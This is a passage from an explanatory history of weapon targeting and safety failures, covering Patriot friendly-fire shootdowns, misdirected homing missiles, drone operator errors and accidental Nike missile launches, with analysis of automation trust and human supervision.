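The warhead had a safeguard meant to protect the submarine. A small impeller, turned by the water flowing past, armed the exploder only after the torpedo had run about 200 yards. But the impeller measured distance travelled through the water, which equals distance from the submarine only if the torpedo runs straight. At 29 knots, a torpedo covers about 325 yards in 20 seconds. If this one ran roughly a full circle in that time, the circle was only about 100 yards across, so the torpedo was still close to Tang when the warhead armed.

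The same report cites evidence that another submarine, Tullibee, had sunk herself in this way seven months earlier. It adds that the Navy was developing an anti-circular-run device. Such a device stops the motor or blocks the exploder if the torpedo turns too far from its launch heading.

A homing torpedo can turn back toward the submarine that fired it even if its steering works perfectly. The German T-5 followed propeller noise, which could come from the submarine that had just fired it. The U-boat command twice told its captains to dive deep after firing one. Simply limiting how far such a torpedo can turn could interfere with homing, because it may have to circle to find its target.

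Postwar American engineers therefore restricted where and when the torpedo could search. According to an essay at NavWeaps, the Mark 35 ran to the target area before its seeker began to search. The crew could set upper and lower depth limits so that a torpedo pursuing a submarine would not home on ships above it. The sound transducer hung like a pendulum to keep its beam level, which reduced echoes from the surface and the seabed. The torpedo also had an anti-circular feature.

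All of these measures narrow the window in which a weapon can attack, but none of them identifies the target. During an exercise against the submarine Manta, the destroyer Sarsfield fired a Mark 35 torpedo that searched, attacked and made a solid hit. Sonar crews on both vessels heard the impact, but the torpedo had not hit Manta. The review board declared the run invalid, and people on the exercise wondered whether the torpedo had hit a foreign submarine that was spying on them.

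### Siberia Airlines Flight 1812

On 4 October 2001 a Tupolev Tu-154 flying from Tel Aviv to Novosibirsk was crossing the Black Sea at 11,100 metres while Ukrainian forces held a missile exercise in Crimea. According to Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Tupolev Tu-154M RA-85693, Thursday 4 October 2001*, an S-200 missile missed its target drone, homed on the airliner and exploded about 15 metres above it. All 78 people aboard died.

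The S-200, a Soviet system of the 1960s, uses semi-active homing, and its illuminating radar is on the ground. Even a beam one degree wide is more than four kilometres across at 250 kilometres, so an airliner well beyond a drone can be inside it. An airliner also usually reflects the beam far more strongly than a target drone does. This would explain the missile's behaviour, though it is an inference from how such systems work.

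The evidence that a missile hit the aircraft is strong. FlightGlobal reported that investigators had found shrapnel damage, apparent S-200 parts in the wreckage and traces of the type of explosive used in the missile on victims' clothing. Eight days after the crash, the head of the Russian commission blamed an anti-aircraft warhead. Ukraine's security chief, who sat on the same commission, said only that the cause could be an unintentional hit. The RFE/RL (2001) report of that day attributed the missile to Ukrainian warships, but the official report's final statement places the launch on land near Feodosia.

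Responsibility was harder to settle. The commission found nothing wrong with the aircraft and, as Flight International reported, attributed the crash to "force majeure", a legal term for events beyond anyone's control. The term fits poorly, because the exercise was planned and took place within missile range of an airway. Ukraine flew another Tu-154 along the same track in November and ran a computerised test of how the strike could have happened. It later paid the victims' relatives $15.6 million, or $200,000 for each person killed, according to the Kyiv Post. The airline sued the Ukrainian Defence Ministry in 2004 over the loss of the aircraft.

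### How Patriot classified aircraft

Patriot, the US Army's main air defence missile system, entered service in 1984. It selects a target in two separate steps. A radar and computer on the ground first classify each moving object, and the missile's own guidance then finds the object in the air. In March and April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen.

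Patriot fires only after an operator authorizes the shot in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an earlier system the Army built to shoot down nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Almost anything arriving at that altitude would be hostile, whereas Patriot worked lower down, among airliners and friendly fighters.

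Hawley is an engineering psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. His early studies supported the view that the automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft, and the Army initially instructed crews not to use it. That changed with the 1991 Gulf War, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to manage each step. Despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, the Army left the war confident in the automatic mode.

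### The Tornado

An anti-radiation missile homes on radar transmitters, so it directly threatens a Patriot crew. Patriot recognized such missiles by their flight profile and other signs, including the lack of a reply to an identification signal. The U.S. Army's criteria were very broad because it had based them on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. A British inquiry, summarized in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), concluded that the Army should have based the criteria on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

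At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait. The pilot had just begun his descent, which matched the criteria for an anti-radiation missile. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw the anti-radiation missile symbol coming straight at them. They sent an identification signal and got no answer. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired, killing both men in the Tornado instantly.

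The missing reply had causes in both the aircraft and the Patriot battery. The Tornado's transponder probably lost power without triggering a warning in the cockpit, and the inquiry found no firm evidence that it replied to any signal during the mission. The battery could send the encrypted signal but lacked the codes for a simpler one that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so its crew could reach headquarters only through another battery's radio and lacked a wider picture of air traffic.

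The inquiry also found that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. US Central Command's investigation emphasized the transponder. It found that the crew had followed the existing rules, as reported in *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but counted the rules among the causes.

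### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was shot down, Patriot units kept their launchers on standby so that commanders could check again before anything fired, but the computers stayed in automatic mode.

Shortly after midnight on 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying a US Navy F/A-18 over south-central Iraq when a Patriot battalion's screens showed a ballistic missile. According to Hawley, there was no missile, and electromagnetic interference affecting the radar had produced the track. The officer directing the battalion ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare them, but the computer was in automatic mode and fired once a launcher was ready. The interceptor flew to where the missile should have been, switched on its seeker and found White's aircraft instead.

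The computer pointed the seeker's window at the wrong part of the sky. The seeker then followed the object that happened to be in the window, as the Bat's seeker had done.

*Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) describes what the crew saw that night, based on unnamed Army sources. Riggs was a television reporter who had spent time with the battalion before the incident. According to his sources, the symbol looked more credible than any earlier false track. Several batteries appeared to be tracking it, and the computer showed a launch point in Iraq and a predicted impact on the battery's own position. An operator could have pressed a tab to see whether the object was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but the interceptors launched before anyone did. The crew then saw the target disappear and celebrated.

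About 100 miles to the south, officers at a second battery saw the symbol for the other F/A-18 in White's flight change to a missile symbol. They had orders to launch, but they were farther back and had more time, so they checked the flight data and held their fire.

Accounts differ on who, if anyone, chose to shoot. Hawley describes an automatic launch that the director set off by accident. A 2019 study by the Center for Naval Analyses, quoted in Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, says that an operator approved the computer's recommendation without checking it independently. An Army board wanted to reprimand the director for not aborting the missile in flight, which Hawley considered unfair. Nobody can fully reconstruct the sequence because, according to Riggs, none of the battalion's data recorders was working.

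In a third incident, the pilot of an American fighter took a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site and fired on it. Fox News reported that the Patriot had been tracking the fighter by mistake.

### Rare errors among 41,000 flights

Patriot did well at its main job of stopping ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that Patriot engaged all nine that threatened the areas it was defending and certainly stopped eight. But coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days.

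If the chance of shooting down a friendly aircraft on any one sortie is *e*, with N sorties and M real missiles engaged, the friendly share of all engagements is

eN / (eN + M)

Two losses in 41,000 sorties is a low error rate, with *e* at about 1 in 20,500, but two of the eleven engagements, or 18 percent, were of friendly aircraft. Reducing that share to 1 percent would have required an *e* of about 1 in 450,000. A classifier that works well in a heavy missile attack can therefore be dangerous at the same error rate when nearly everything in the sky is friendly.

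The board said that the software, displays and operating rules suited heavy missile attacks but were poorly suited to this war. It asked for more operator control and for repairs to the encrypted identification system, which had been failing in exercises for years.

### What Hawley concluded

Hawley agreed that crews needed more control but doubted that they could exercise it well. A general had asked his laboratory how to keep operators alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answered that people are very poor at this. They learn to stop checking when the machine is right for long stretches, and they need time to work out what is happening when it goes wrong. He concluded that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automated, regardless of the rules on human control.

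He set three conditions for using such systems prudently. Users have to accept that the system can be wrong and learn from experience when to trust it. Operators need long practice with hard cases, but the Army had drilled them in routine procedures. And developers need to test people and machine together early enough to change the design.

Hawley had a stake in this argument because he had warned about the problem in a 1992 paper that the Army did not act on. But the Defense Science Board also criticized the same habits of trust. Hawley did not oppose automation, and he wrote that operators who intervene too much in a mass missile attack could be overwhelmed.

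The Army later told its crews to engage aircraft and cruise missiles only in manual mode. Brookings notes that crews still typically engage ballistic and anti-radiation missiles automatically. They could therefore still automatically engage an aircraft that the computer misclassifies as an anti-radiation missile, as it did the Tornado.

### When a trained network does the recognizing

In the 1940s the psychologist B. F. Skinner proposed guiding bombs with pigeons that had learned to recognise the target. He trained them to peck at an image of it on a screen, and planned to put three of them in the nose of a Pelican glide bomb, where off-centre pecks would correct its course. The method worked in demonstrations on the ground, but Navy officials dismissed it as impractical.

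A neural network does the pigeons' job with arithmetic. It is a large set of adjustable numbers that engineers tune on labelled pictures until it usually gives the right label. For a new picture, it computes a score z for each class it was trained on and turns the scores into probabilities:

p(class i) = e^(zᵢ) / Σ e^(zⱼ)

Suppose a network classifies objects as tank, truck or bus, and gives a picture scores of 4, 1 and 0. It then reports a tank with 94 percent probability, though the picture may show a combine harvester. The three probabilities have to add up to one, so 94 percent means only that the object resembles a tank far more than a truck or a bus. Engineers can add a class for "none of these", but they cannot photograph everything that might turn up in a war. Arthur Holland Michel, a researcher quoted by Brookings, argues that the battlefield will always vary more than the data used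 to build and test such systems.

A network is much more selective than the Bat's receiver, but it still follows the strongest response among the choices its designers gave it. Patriot's criteria for identifying missiles had a similar flaw, since an aircraft with a dead transponder could meet them.

Better target recognition cannot correct outdated target data. In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade with satellite-guided bombs, killing three people. The United States said that it had meant to hit a Yugoslav arms agency and that its databases still showed the embassy at an old address. China rejected that explanation. If the American account is true, the bombs worked as intended, and a network that compared the building with a picture in the target file would have found a match.

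Human approval can fail too. On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 returning to its carrier in the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. Both airmen in the downed jet survived. Cruise missiles and drones had been attacking the ships. The Navy published its findings in late 2025. TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)* reproduces the summary, which attributes the shootdown to too little joint training between the cruiser and the carrier group, poor cohesion, and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning crew members who speak up against a bad decision. The incident shows that having people in charge of firing does not guarantee against the mistakes of 2003, but it is not evidence about neural networks. Armed forces publish very little about how often their recognition networks err in combat.

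### Fewer mistakes, or the same mistake many times

There is a good case that machines could reduce such errors. Scharre's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) is mostly about the dangers, but he accepts that machines may well outperform people in normal conditions. Machines could also run every check every time, including the speed check that nobody made before the F/A-18 was hit.

The crew that shot down the Tornado fired because they believed a missile was about to hit them. Larry Lewis argues in the Center for Naval Analyses study that an uncrewed weapon can wait for a better look, at the risk of being destroyed. This works when the weapon is defending only itself. If it is protecting troops or a city, waiting puts them at risk, and the pressure to fire early returns.

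Scharre worries most that identical weapons can fail together. Suppose that 100 drones each have a 1 percent chance of picking a wrong target on a given day. If their errors are independent, an average of one drone per day picks a wrong target, and the chance that ten or more do so on the same day is less than one in a million. Suppose instead that the drones share software that fails only under a certain condition, such as fresh snow on vehicles, which occurs on one day in a hundred. The average is still one error a day, but on the snowy day all 100 drones attack the wrong target. The two fleets would look the same in a test that reported only the average. The damage then depends on how long people take to notice the failure and stop the weapons.

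Shared software also has an advantage over warnings passed between people, since one correction can fix every copy. Before the 2003 invasion, a Patriot battery in Jordan had seen false missile tracks, but according to an internal Army report quoted by Riggs, nobody told the units in Kuwait that supported the Marines. However, someone must first discover the fault, and the rare condition that reveals it may first occur in combat.

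The day after White's death, according to Riggs's sources, the screen of the battery that had shot him down showed fifteen ballistic missiles at once. The tracks were probably friendly aircraft. The battery had lost contact with its headquarters and had authority to fire, but its officers no longer trusted the system and did nothing.

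## Operator error in guiding and supervising

The Patriot crews of 2003 supervised a computer that aimed the missiles. Most earlier operators had to aim their weapons themselves, from the ground or another aircraft, and their errors often came from limits on what they could see and how quickly they could respond.

### Flying from the ground

A pilot in a cockpit can feel the seat push against him in a turn, hear the engine lose power, feel the airframe shake before a stall, and turn his head to look around. A remote operator usually has one camera picture and some instruments.

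On 12 October 1973, NASA pilot Einar Enevoldson flew an unmanned scale model of the F-15 fighter for nine minutes from a ground cockpit. Merlin reports that his heart rate reached 130 to 140 beats a minute, compared with the 70 to 80 typical of his piloted test flights. Enevoldson found that his workload rose without the physical cues of flight and that time seemed to speed up. When he repeated the mission in a simulator, the pace felt right only at 1.5 times real speed.

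At his suggestion, the team then ran its simulator practice at 1.4 times real speed, and Bill Dana, who flew the model that December, agreed that this was more realistic. Dana usually worried before a research aircraft was launched and was calm afterward, but with the model he was calm until launch and tense from then on. Novelty may explain some of this, but both men were experienced research pilots, and neither was dealing with an emergency.

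### The steering loop

An operator steering a drone manually repeats four steps while the drone keeps moving. He sees an error, such as a target that has moved left of centre in the picture. He judges how large the error is and whether it is growing, sends a correction, and waits to see the effect before sending another.

The US Navy's BQM-74E target drone can fly at 515 knots, according to a Navy investigation quoted in Navy Matters' *Chancellorsville Drone Strike Accident* (2019). At that speed, it travels 265 metres during a one-second delay by its operator. If its heading is 10 degrees wrong, that second also takes it 46 metres off course, nearly three times the width of a cruiser. The TDR-1 assault drone of 1944 flew at 162 mph, so in the same second it would have travelled 72 metres and gone about 13 metres off course.

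Waiting is the hardest step. An operator who sees no response may repeat the command, and then both commands take effect. The drone can then overshoot in growing swings, as it does under an autopilot with too much gain. In the simplest model, he commands a rate of turn equal to *K* times the heading error, but the drone responds to the error as it was *T* seconds earlier. The swings die away only if

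K × T < π/2 ≈ 1.57

With a one-second delay, the operator must answer a 10-degree error with a turn of less than 15.7 degrees per second. With a two-second delay, the limit is 7.9 degrees per second. A long delay forces him to correct gently, which takes more distance, and he has little distance left close to the target.

Radio adds almost no delay over a few miles, but a link through a geostationary satellite, about 36,000 kilometres up, adds nearly half a second even if the equipment at each end is instantaneous. The command has to travel up to the satellite and back down, and so does the picture that shows its effect. This is one reason local crews with a direct radio link have traditionally handled the Reaper's takeoffs and landings.

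Control also fails if only the picture and instrument readings stop arriving. On 13 June 2021, a Reaper was starting its takeoff run when its crew lost the downlink, just after the pilot had been correcting a pull to the left. AFSOC, the US Air Force's special operations command, reports that the pull then continued uncorrected and the aircraft crashed before leaving the ground.

### The TDR-1 in the Solomons

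The TDR-1 was a cheap twin-engined aircraft of pressed wood over a steel-tube frame. The piano-maker Wurlitzer made the wooden parts and the bicycle-maker Schwinn made the frame. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command, three people flew it in turn. A controller on the ground launched it, and the pilot of an Avenger torpedo bomber took over in the air. Once the Avenger had joined up with the drone, the pilot passed control to a man in his rear cockpit, who steered the drone to the target by television.

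According to Layton (2018), the Avenger stayed 8 to 12 kilometres outside the range of the guns on the ground, and few of the unit's men had seen a television set before they joined. Air & Space Magazine's *The First Drone Strike—in 1944* describes the picture on the five-inch screen as green, high in contrast and good enough for spotting ships on the horizon. In a trial in April 1942, a drone's camera picked up a towed raft four miles away, and the controller, 30 miles from the drone, flew it into the raft.

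A gun pit in the jungle was much harder to see. The Navy's television system scanned 350 lines, 40 times a second, according to *Military Television Equipment Built by RCA*. If the lens took in 30 degrees from top to bottom, each line covered about 2.4 metres at a distance of one mile. At that distance, 22 seconds before impact, a gun pit five metres across would have been two lines thick in a picture with few shades between black and white.

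The picture also showed direction much better than distance. A target doubles in size on the screen each time the distance halves. For a TDR-1 four miles out, the first doubling took 44 seconds, but the doubling between 200 and 100 metres took 1.4 seconds. A controller whose drone was slightly too high might not have noticed until it was too late to correct.

Pacific Wrecks' *Special Task Air Group One (STAG-1)* reproduces the unit's war diary, which gives the results by day.

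| Date in 1944 | Drones | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 Sept | 4 | Beached ship | Two hits, one of them "probable"; one fell astern; one lost on the way |
| 1 Oct | 8 | Guns and a bridge | One landed among heavy guns; most of the others fell near the guns or in their general area |
| 5 Oct | 4 | Supply caves | One hit; one missed; two lost to apparent radio interference |
| 9 Oct | 4 | Bridge | No hits; gunfire brought down two or three |
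| 15 Oct | 4 | Same bridge | No hits; television failed on three |
| 17 Oct | 4 | Rabaul town | Two hits; one fell west of the town; one lost to material failure |
| 18 Oct | 3 | Lighthouse | Two came close, one of which did not explode; one lost |
| 19 Oct | 2 | Guns | One lost; one dropped bombs on the beach and just short of it |
| 20 Oct | 3 | Guns, then a ship | One hit the ship; two lost before reaching it |
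| 23 Oct | 6 | Beached ships | Three hits; two overshot; one lost |
| 26 Oct | 4 | Lighthouse and Rabaul | Lighthouse destroyed; two hits in the town; one diverted |

These entries add up to 46 drones, the number Werrell says the Navy expended. He counts 17 that never reached the target area, while Air & Space Magazine counts 15 lost on the way. The Naval History and Heritage Command gives 50 launches and 31 hits. Its figures may include the four drones flown in a demonstration that July, and its "hits" are closer to the number of drones that arrived than to the 18 hits in the *Directory of U.S. Military Rockets and Missiles*.

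Werrell attributes those 17 losses to mechanical faults (9), television faults (5) and enemy fire (3), but he gives no causes for misses by the 29 drones that arrived. If 18 of those 29 hit, any steering mistakes would be among the other 11. However, some of those 11 probably carried bombs that did not explode, and a controller with a poor television picture could have missed despite steering as well as possible.

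The results by target support the view that the picture on the screen caused many of the misses. Six of the nine drones that made a run at a beached ship hit it, counting one "probable" hit. Of the eight sent against guns and a bridge on 1 October, only one clearly came down among the guns, and another crashed about four miles beyond the hill it was meant to hit. A ship has a clear outline against water. A Navy review similarly concluded that the drone could make precise attacks on a target of "sufficient size and sufficient definition" to show up on the screen.

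A good operator could sometimes make up for a technical fault. On 15 October three drones lost their television pictures near Rabaul and crashed away from the bridge. When another had picture trouble over Rabaul's harbour on 26 October, its controller flew it out to sea and crashed it on anti-aircraft positions, his secondary target.

### A clearer picture in Afghanistan

In 2011, during a firefight involving US Marines in Afghanistan, a Predator crew watched figures in a field on infrared. The pilot first warned that they might be animals, then saw small white flashes and took them for enemy gunfire. An analyst in Indiana, whose job was to help prevent mistakes, saw the same flashes but noticed that they pointed away from the Marines under attack. Thirty-one seconds after the pilot reported the flashes, Marines watching from a base 12 miles away decided to strike, according to the Los Angeles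 Times' *Multiple missteps led to drone killing U.S. troops in Afghanistan*.

The figures were Americans, and the missile killed two of them. The Portland Press Herald calls these the first known friendly-fire deaths from a drone attack. The Pentagon's report placed much of the blame on one man, who could have called off the strike until launch. But it attributed the deaths to "miscommunications" and found nobody culpably negligent.

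The drone's camera was far better than the TDR-1's, and the crew had more time because the drone was not about to crash into anything. The picture still could not show whose side the men were on. More people were watching than in 1944, and one of them had noticed the detail that mattered, but the attack went ahead.

### USS Chancellorsville

On 16 November 2013 a BQM-74 target drone flew into the cruiser USS Chancellorsville off Point Mugu. A control team on shore had aimed the drone at the ship to test her defences against missiles. It was supposed to turn away before it reached her, but it kept going after the team sent the command to turn.

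The drone that hit the USS *Chancellorsville* in 2013 made a three-foot hole in the ship's side and started a fire. Two sailors suffered minor burns. NBC San Diego's *Human Error Contributed to Drone Crash Into Navy Ship* reports that repairs took about six months and cost $30 million. The Navy later decorated five sailors for fighting the fire, according to its *Chancellorsville Sailors Awarded Medals for Heroism and Bravery Following 2013 Drone Strike* (2015).

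The investigation named equipment failure as the main cause. Someone had configured the control system wrongly, which overloaded its network with messages and made it unstable. The system also used a crowded part of the radio spectrum. The control team knew the system had failed or behaved oddly several times that day, but launched the drone anyway and did not warn the ship.

The drone struck the ship at 13:14:00, and the test conductor called "Rogue Drone" 17 seconds later, at 13:14:17. A BQM-74E at top speed covers 4.5 kilometres in that time. Nobody aboard the ship raised the alarm either, and the crew ignored a recommendation from the ship's weapons system to fire.

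Their displays in earlier exercises help explain their inaction. According to passages quoted by Navy Matters, radar tracks would "coast", appearing to approach the ship even after the drone had turned away. A crew who had seen this would have learned that an incoming symbol at close range was usually harmless. A reader of the same site quotes the report as describing a "widespread belief in the Fleet" that shooting down such a drone within two nautical miles would damage the ship with fragments. The drone can cover that distance in 14 seconds, so anyone who believed this had to decide whether to fire more than 14 seconds before impact.

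Admiral Harry Harris, commander of the Pacific Fleet, wrote that almost everyone involved had thought a collision extremely unlikely, and blamed "false confidence in the system". He took administrative action against the captain and three other officers of the watch team. The captain kept his command, according to Claims Journal (2014). Harris also questioned whether the control team on shore was still fit to serve the fleet's ships.

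Operator error is a fair finding if the operator had the information, time to use it, and practice in doing so. By that standard, the control team made the clearest error when it decided to launch, because it knew about the faults and nothing forced it to continue. The case against the ship's officers is weaker. They had a recommendation to fire, which counts against them, but nobody had told them about the morning's faults, and they had learned from their displays to expect false approaches. Punishing them might make the next crew more alert, but it would not fix the radar display.

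### Errors in setting up the controls

The throttle lever in an ordinary aircraft connects to that aircraft's engine, but a drone's control station is a separate machine. It can often fly more than one type of drone or take over from another station, so someone has to set it up correctly each time.

In November 2015 a Reaper in the Middle East suffered a generator fault, and its crew diverted it to another launch and recovery crew. The second crew tried to take control without calibrating their station for a Reaper. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the drone went into reverse thrust, stalled and lost height. In a separate crash in Nevada, contract technicians had set up the throttle wrongly, and the pilot who did the preflight check skipped part of the checklist. A different pilot then took over and moved the throttle to change height, not knowing the settings were wrong.

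Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that in 2023 a crew chief and a pilot at Victorville, California, both missed a wrong reading before takeoff. The gauge for angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, showed 6.5 to 7 degrees instead of minus 1. This was clearly an error by the crew, but a computer could have compared the two numbers and stopped the takeoff.

A Reaper crashed at Syracuse, New York, in 2020 because its operators mixed up two levers. AviationPros' *Gone in 65 Seconds* (2021) reports that the aircraft lost power and hit the ground about a minute after takeoff, at a cost of more than $6 million. Pilots in the Second World War made a similar mistake, raising the wheels after landing when they meant to raise the flaps. A repeated mistake like this is a design fault, even if the first person to make it was careless. Differently shaped knobs helped pilots tell the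 levers apart by touch.

### How often is it the operator?

Published estimates of the share of drone mishaps caused by people range from 17 to 60 percent. The highest estimate is based on 221 accidents, so chance would typically shift it by at most six or seven points either way, too little to explain the gap. The mix of aircraft may explain some of it, but differences in definitions probably explain more.

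The share of accidents attributed to operator error depends on how the term is defined, as seven Reaper accidents covered here can illustrate. In four of them, crews or technicians set up, checked or handled the controls wrongly. The other three are the crash at Kanoya in August 2023, the accident with the lost downlink in June 2021, and the engine failure of August 2025. If operator error means only mishandling the controls in flight, it applies to two of the seven, Syracuse and Kanoya, or 29 percent. Including mistakes in preparation raises the count to five, or 71 percent. Because the seven accidents were hand-picked, these percentages don't measure how common such errors are, but the gap between them is about as wide as the range in the published studies.

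A safety officer therefore needs the list of errors more than the percentage. When technicians set a throttle wrongly, a pilot confuses two levers or a crew misreads a video, each error needs a different remedy. This is harder to see when an investigator classifies them all as "human error".

### From steering to supervising

TDR-1 controllers and Hs 293 bombardiers steered their weapons continuously during the attack. Operators today often enter a route and watch a computer fly it. Merlin calls the first arrangement "human-in-the-loop" and the second "human-on-the-loop".

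Automation removes many chances for steering mistakes, and no operator could steadily correct a course by hand for 20 hours. But an operator supervising an automated system acts mainly when something has gone wrong. He then has to notice the problem, work out what the computer has been doing, and choose and carry out a response, possibly with little practice in any of these tasks. At the Air Force's earlier rate of 3.8 serious accidents per 100,000 flight hours, a pilot who flew 1,000 hours a year would have one about every 26 years.

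Whether an operator copes with an emergency depends heavily on how much time he has. In August 2025, a damaged wire brought down a Reaper that had flown normally for 19 hours before its fuel flow suddenly jumped. The U.S. Air Force report shows that the computer tried to restart the engine within five seconds. The crew had height to spare and followed their checklist as the aircraft glided down, making their first manual attempt nearly seven minutes after the failure. At Kanoya, the aircraft was just above a runway, and the U.S. Air Force timeline shows that it stalled only four seconds after the link returned.

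Simulators can provide some of the missing practice, and Enevoldson's experience suggests running them faster than real time. Designers can also give the supervisor more time, for example by having the drone climb or circle until he takes over. Neither measure helps much if the emergency begins a few metres above the ground.

### One person, several drones

In 1944 a pilot and a controller in one Avenger flew one TDR-1. The Reaper of August 2025 had a pilot and a sensor operator at its controls, and an operations supervisor and a liaison officer were also involved. Armed forces now want one person to supervise several drones.

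Researchers call the number of robots that one person can manage "fan-out". In its simplest form it is

N = (U + A) / A

where *U* is how long a drone can safely fly unattended and *A* is how long the supervisor needs to deal with it each time. If a drone can fly for five minutes between one-minute checks, one person can in theory manage six.

At the limit of six drones, the supervisor has no spare time, because each drone needs his attention a sixth of the time. If those needs arise at random, two or more drones will need him at once about 26 percent of the time. With three drones, the figure falls to 7 percent. The supervisor also has to recall each drone's situation when he switches to it. If this adds 20 seconds to each check, the limit falls from six drones to four.

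The drones may not need help at random times either, since jamming or a shared software fault can affect all of them at once. The last of six would then wait five minutes for help, and at the TDR-1's modest speed it would fly 13.5 miles in that time. A supervisor who seems to have time to spare on a quiet day could therefore be badly overloaded when the drones need him most. More capable drones can wait longer between checks, which raises *U*, but the supervisor then knows less about each one when it needs him.

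Recent demonstrations have tested the drones more than their supervisors. Naval Aviation News (2025) describes a trial in which the US Navy and the company Shield AI flew a target drone under autonomous control, combining live and virtual aircraft. The next trial was to fly up to two of the drones together. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that a swarm of autonomous drones sank the retired frigate USS Simpson in an exercise. This was a poor test of how many drones a person can supervise in combat, because a retired frigate does not jam drones or shoot back. The exercise did show that the Navy lacked dedicated personnel aboard individual ships to coordinate the robots.

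## Unintended firings and explosions

On 14 April 1955, an anti-aircraft missile launched accidentally during a drill at Fort Meade, Maryland. The men at the controls all denied touching the switch that activated it, and they were probably telling the truth.

### How a missile stays put

A missile may have to be ready to fire within minutes, but people work beside it for years, cleaning, testing and repairing it. Its motor and warhead therefore have separate safeguards.

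A solid-fuel booster starts with a squib, a small igniter with a thin wire that heats up when current passes through it. Designers keep current away from the wire by leaving the circuit open in several places. The crew connect the squib's cable late, after testing the launcher for stray voltage. One switch or key arms the circuit and another fires the squib. Metal pins block moving parts until someone pulls them out.

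A warhead's main explosive needs the shock of a smaller charge to set it off. A safety and arming mechanism blocks that shock until sensors detect a condition that normally occurs only in flight, such as sustained hard acceleration, so rough handling alone should not arm the warhead. In January 1966, a nuclear warhead came off a Terrier missile aboard USS Luce in Florida and fell about eight feet. The U.S. Department of Defense recorded only a dent and later removed the event from its list of nuclear accidents.

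Squibs need little power to fire, which makes them easier to set off by mistake. A common American standard requires an igniter to withstand one ampere for five minutes without firing. In a one-ohm wire, that current produces one watt of heat, less than a 1.5-volt torch battery would produce if connected across the wire. Rainwater between two contacts or a plug in the wrong socket can let through enough current to fire the squib.

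A cable can also pick up radio energy, as an antenna does. A 1,000-watt transmitter ten metres away, radiating equally in all directions, produces about 0.8 watts per square metre. At 100 MHz, an unshielded cable 1.5 metres long could collect up to 0.9 watts from this field, almost the igniter's limit. Stray radio signals are one suggested cause of the explosion that killed Joseph Kennedy in 1944.

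### Rainwater at Fort Meade

The missile at Fort Meade was a Nike Ajax, which carried three conventional warheads. The Army had deployed its first Nike battalion there 13 months earlier, according to the Army history *Deployment of the Nike Ajax System*. Procedures at the time required crews to connect the booster's cable whenever a battery went to battle stations, even for practice.

The crew finished their checks, including one for stray voltage, and went underground. Sergeant Stanley Kozak stayed above ground to make sure the launcher locked upright. Before the launcher was fully upright, the booster ignited and the missile flew off at an angle, leaving Kozak with minor burns.

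The investigators blamed a short circuit caused by rainwater in a junction box on the outside of the launcher control trailer. A voltage test checks a circuit only at the time of the test, so it can't rule out water bridging two contacts a minute later.

The warheads did not explode, partly by luck. Nobody had meant to launch the missile, so the crew had left a pin in one of its supports. The support stayed up and tore away wiring as the missile left, which disabled the warheads. The missile probably never accelerated hard enough to arm them anyway.

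The Army told reporters that an automatic detonator had blown up the missile high in the air. Chester Joswick, then a warrant officer with the battery, later said that it had broken up at about 3,000 feet. The booster fell on a trailer park, and burning fuel landed on the Baltimore-Washington Expressway. A resident thought she saw the missile explode twice, but its nose turned up 500 yards from the launcher with the guidance equipment still attached, which fits Joswick's account better. The Army dismissed the battalion's commander even though its board had blamed the rain.

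### A safer part at Middletown

In 1958 the Army was replacing the Nike Ajax's arming mechanisms with safer, more reliable ones. Technicians had to remove two of each missile's three warheads to reach the old parts. On 22 May a missile exploded during this work at Middletown, New Jersey, killing six soldiers and four civilians and seriously injuring three other men.

All seven missiles in that section of the site blew up. A red-hot pellet lit the booster of an eighth, which flew into a hillside, apparently without exploding. The Army history suggests this may have saved six more missiles. Time's *Death in the Neighborhood* reports that the Army had assured residents a Nike battery was no more dangerous than a gas station. According to Monmouth Timeline, a local history site, the base had received the top rating in a safety inspection before the explosion.

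The board of inquiry traced the explosion to a relay cap, a small charge that passes the detonation from a cord to the warhead. It could not tell which cap had gone off, or why. Someone might have damaged a cap, cross-threaded its coupling or overtightened it. Technicians had also been wrapping string or wire around the cord to make the cap fit more snugly. This unauthorized fix closed a gap the designers had left between the cap and the warhead's initiator.

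The Army then inspected all 5,971 armed Nike Ajaxes at sites in the continental United States. It found the fix on 605 of them and damaged caps on 309. Since about one missile in ten had the fix, the parts evidently fitted badly and technicians in many places had adopted the same remedy. The Army also announced new safeguards for the next missile, the Nike Hercules, according to a history of military air disasters quoted in US Deadly Events' *US Army Nike-Ajax Missile Explosion, Battery B near Middleton, NJ*.

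### The nuclear missile at Naha

On 19 June 1959 a Nike Hercules with a nuclear warhead took off by accident at Naha Air Base on Okinawa, then under American rule. The battery was on "blue alert", preparing for a possible launch, and a soldier was connecting a cable to the booster. The launcher was still lowered, so the missile went through the perimeter fence and down towards the sea. The warhead did not detonate.

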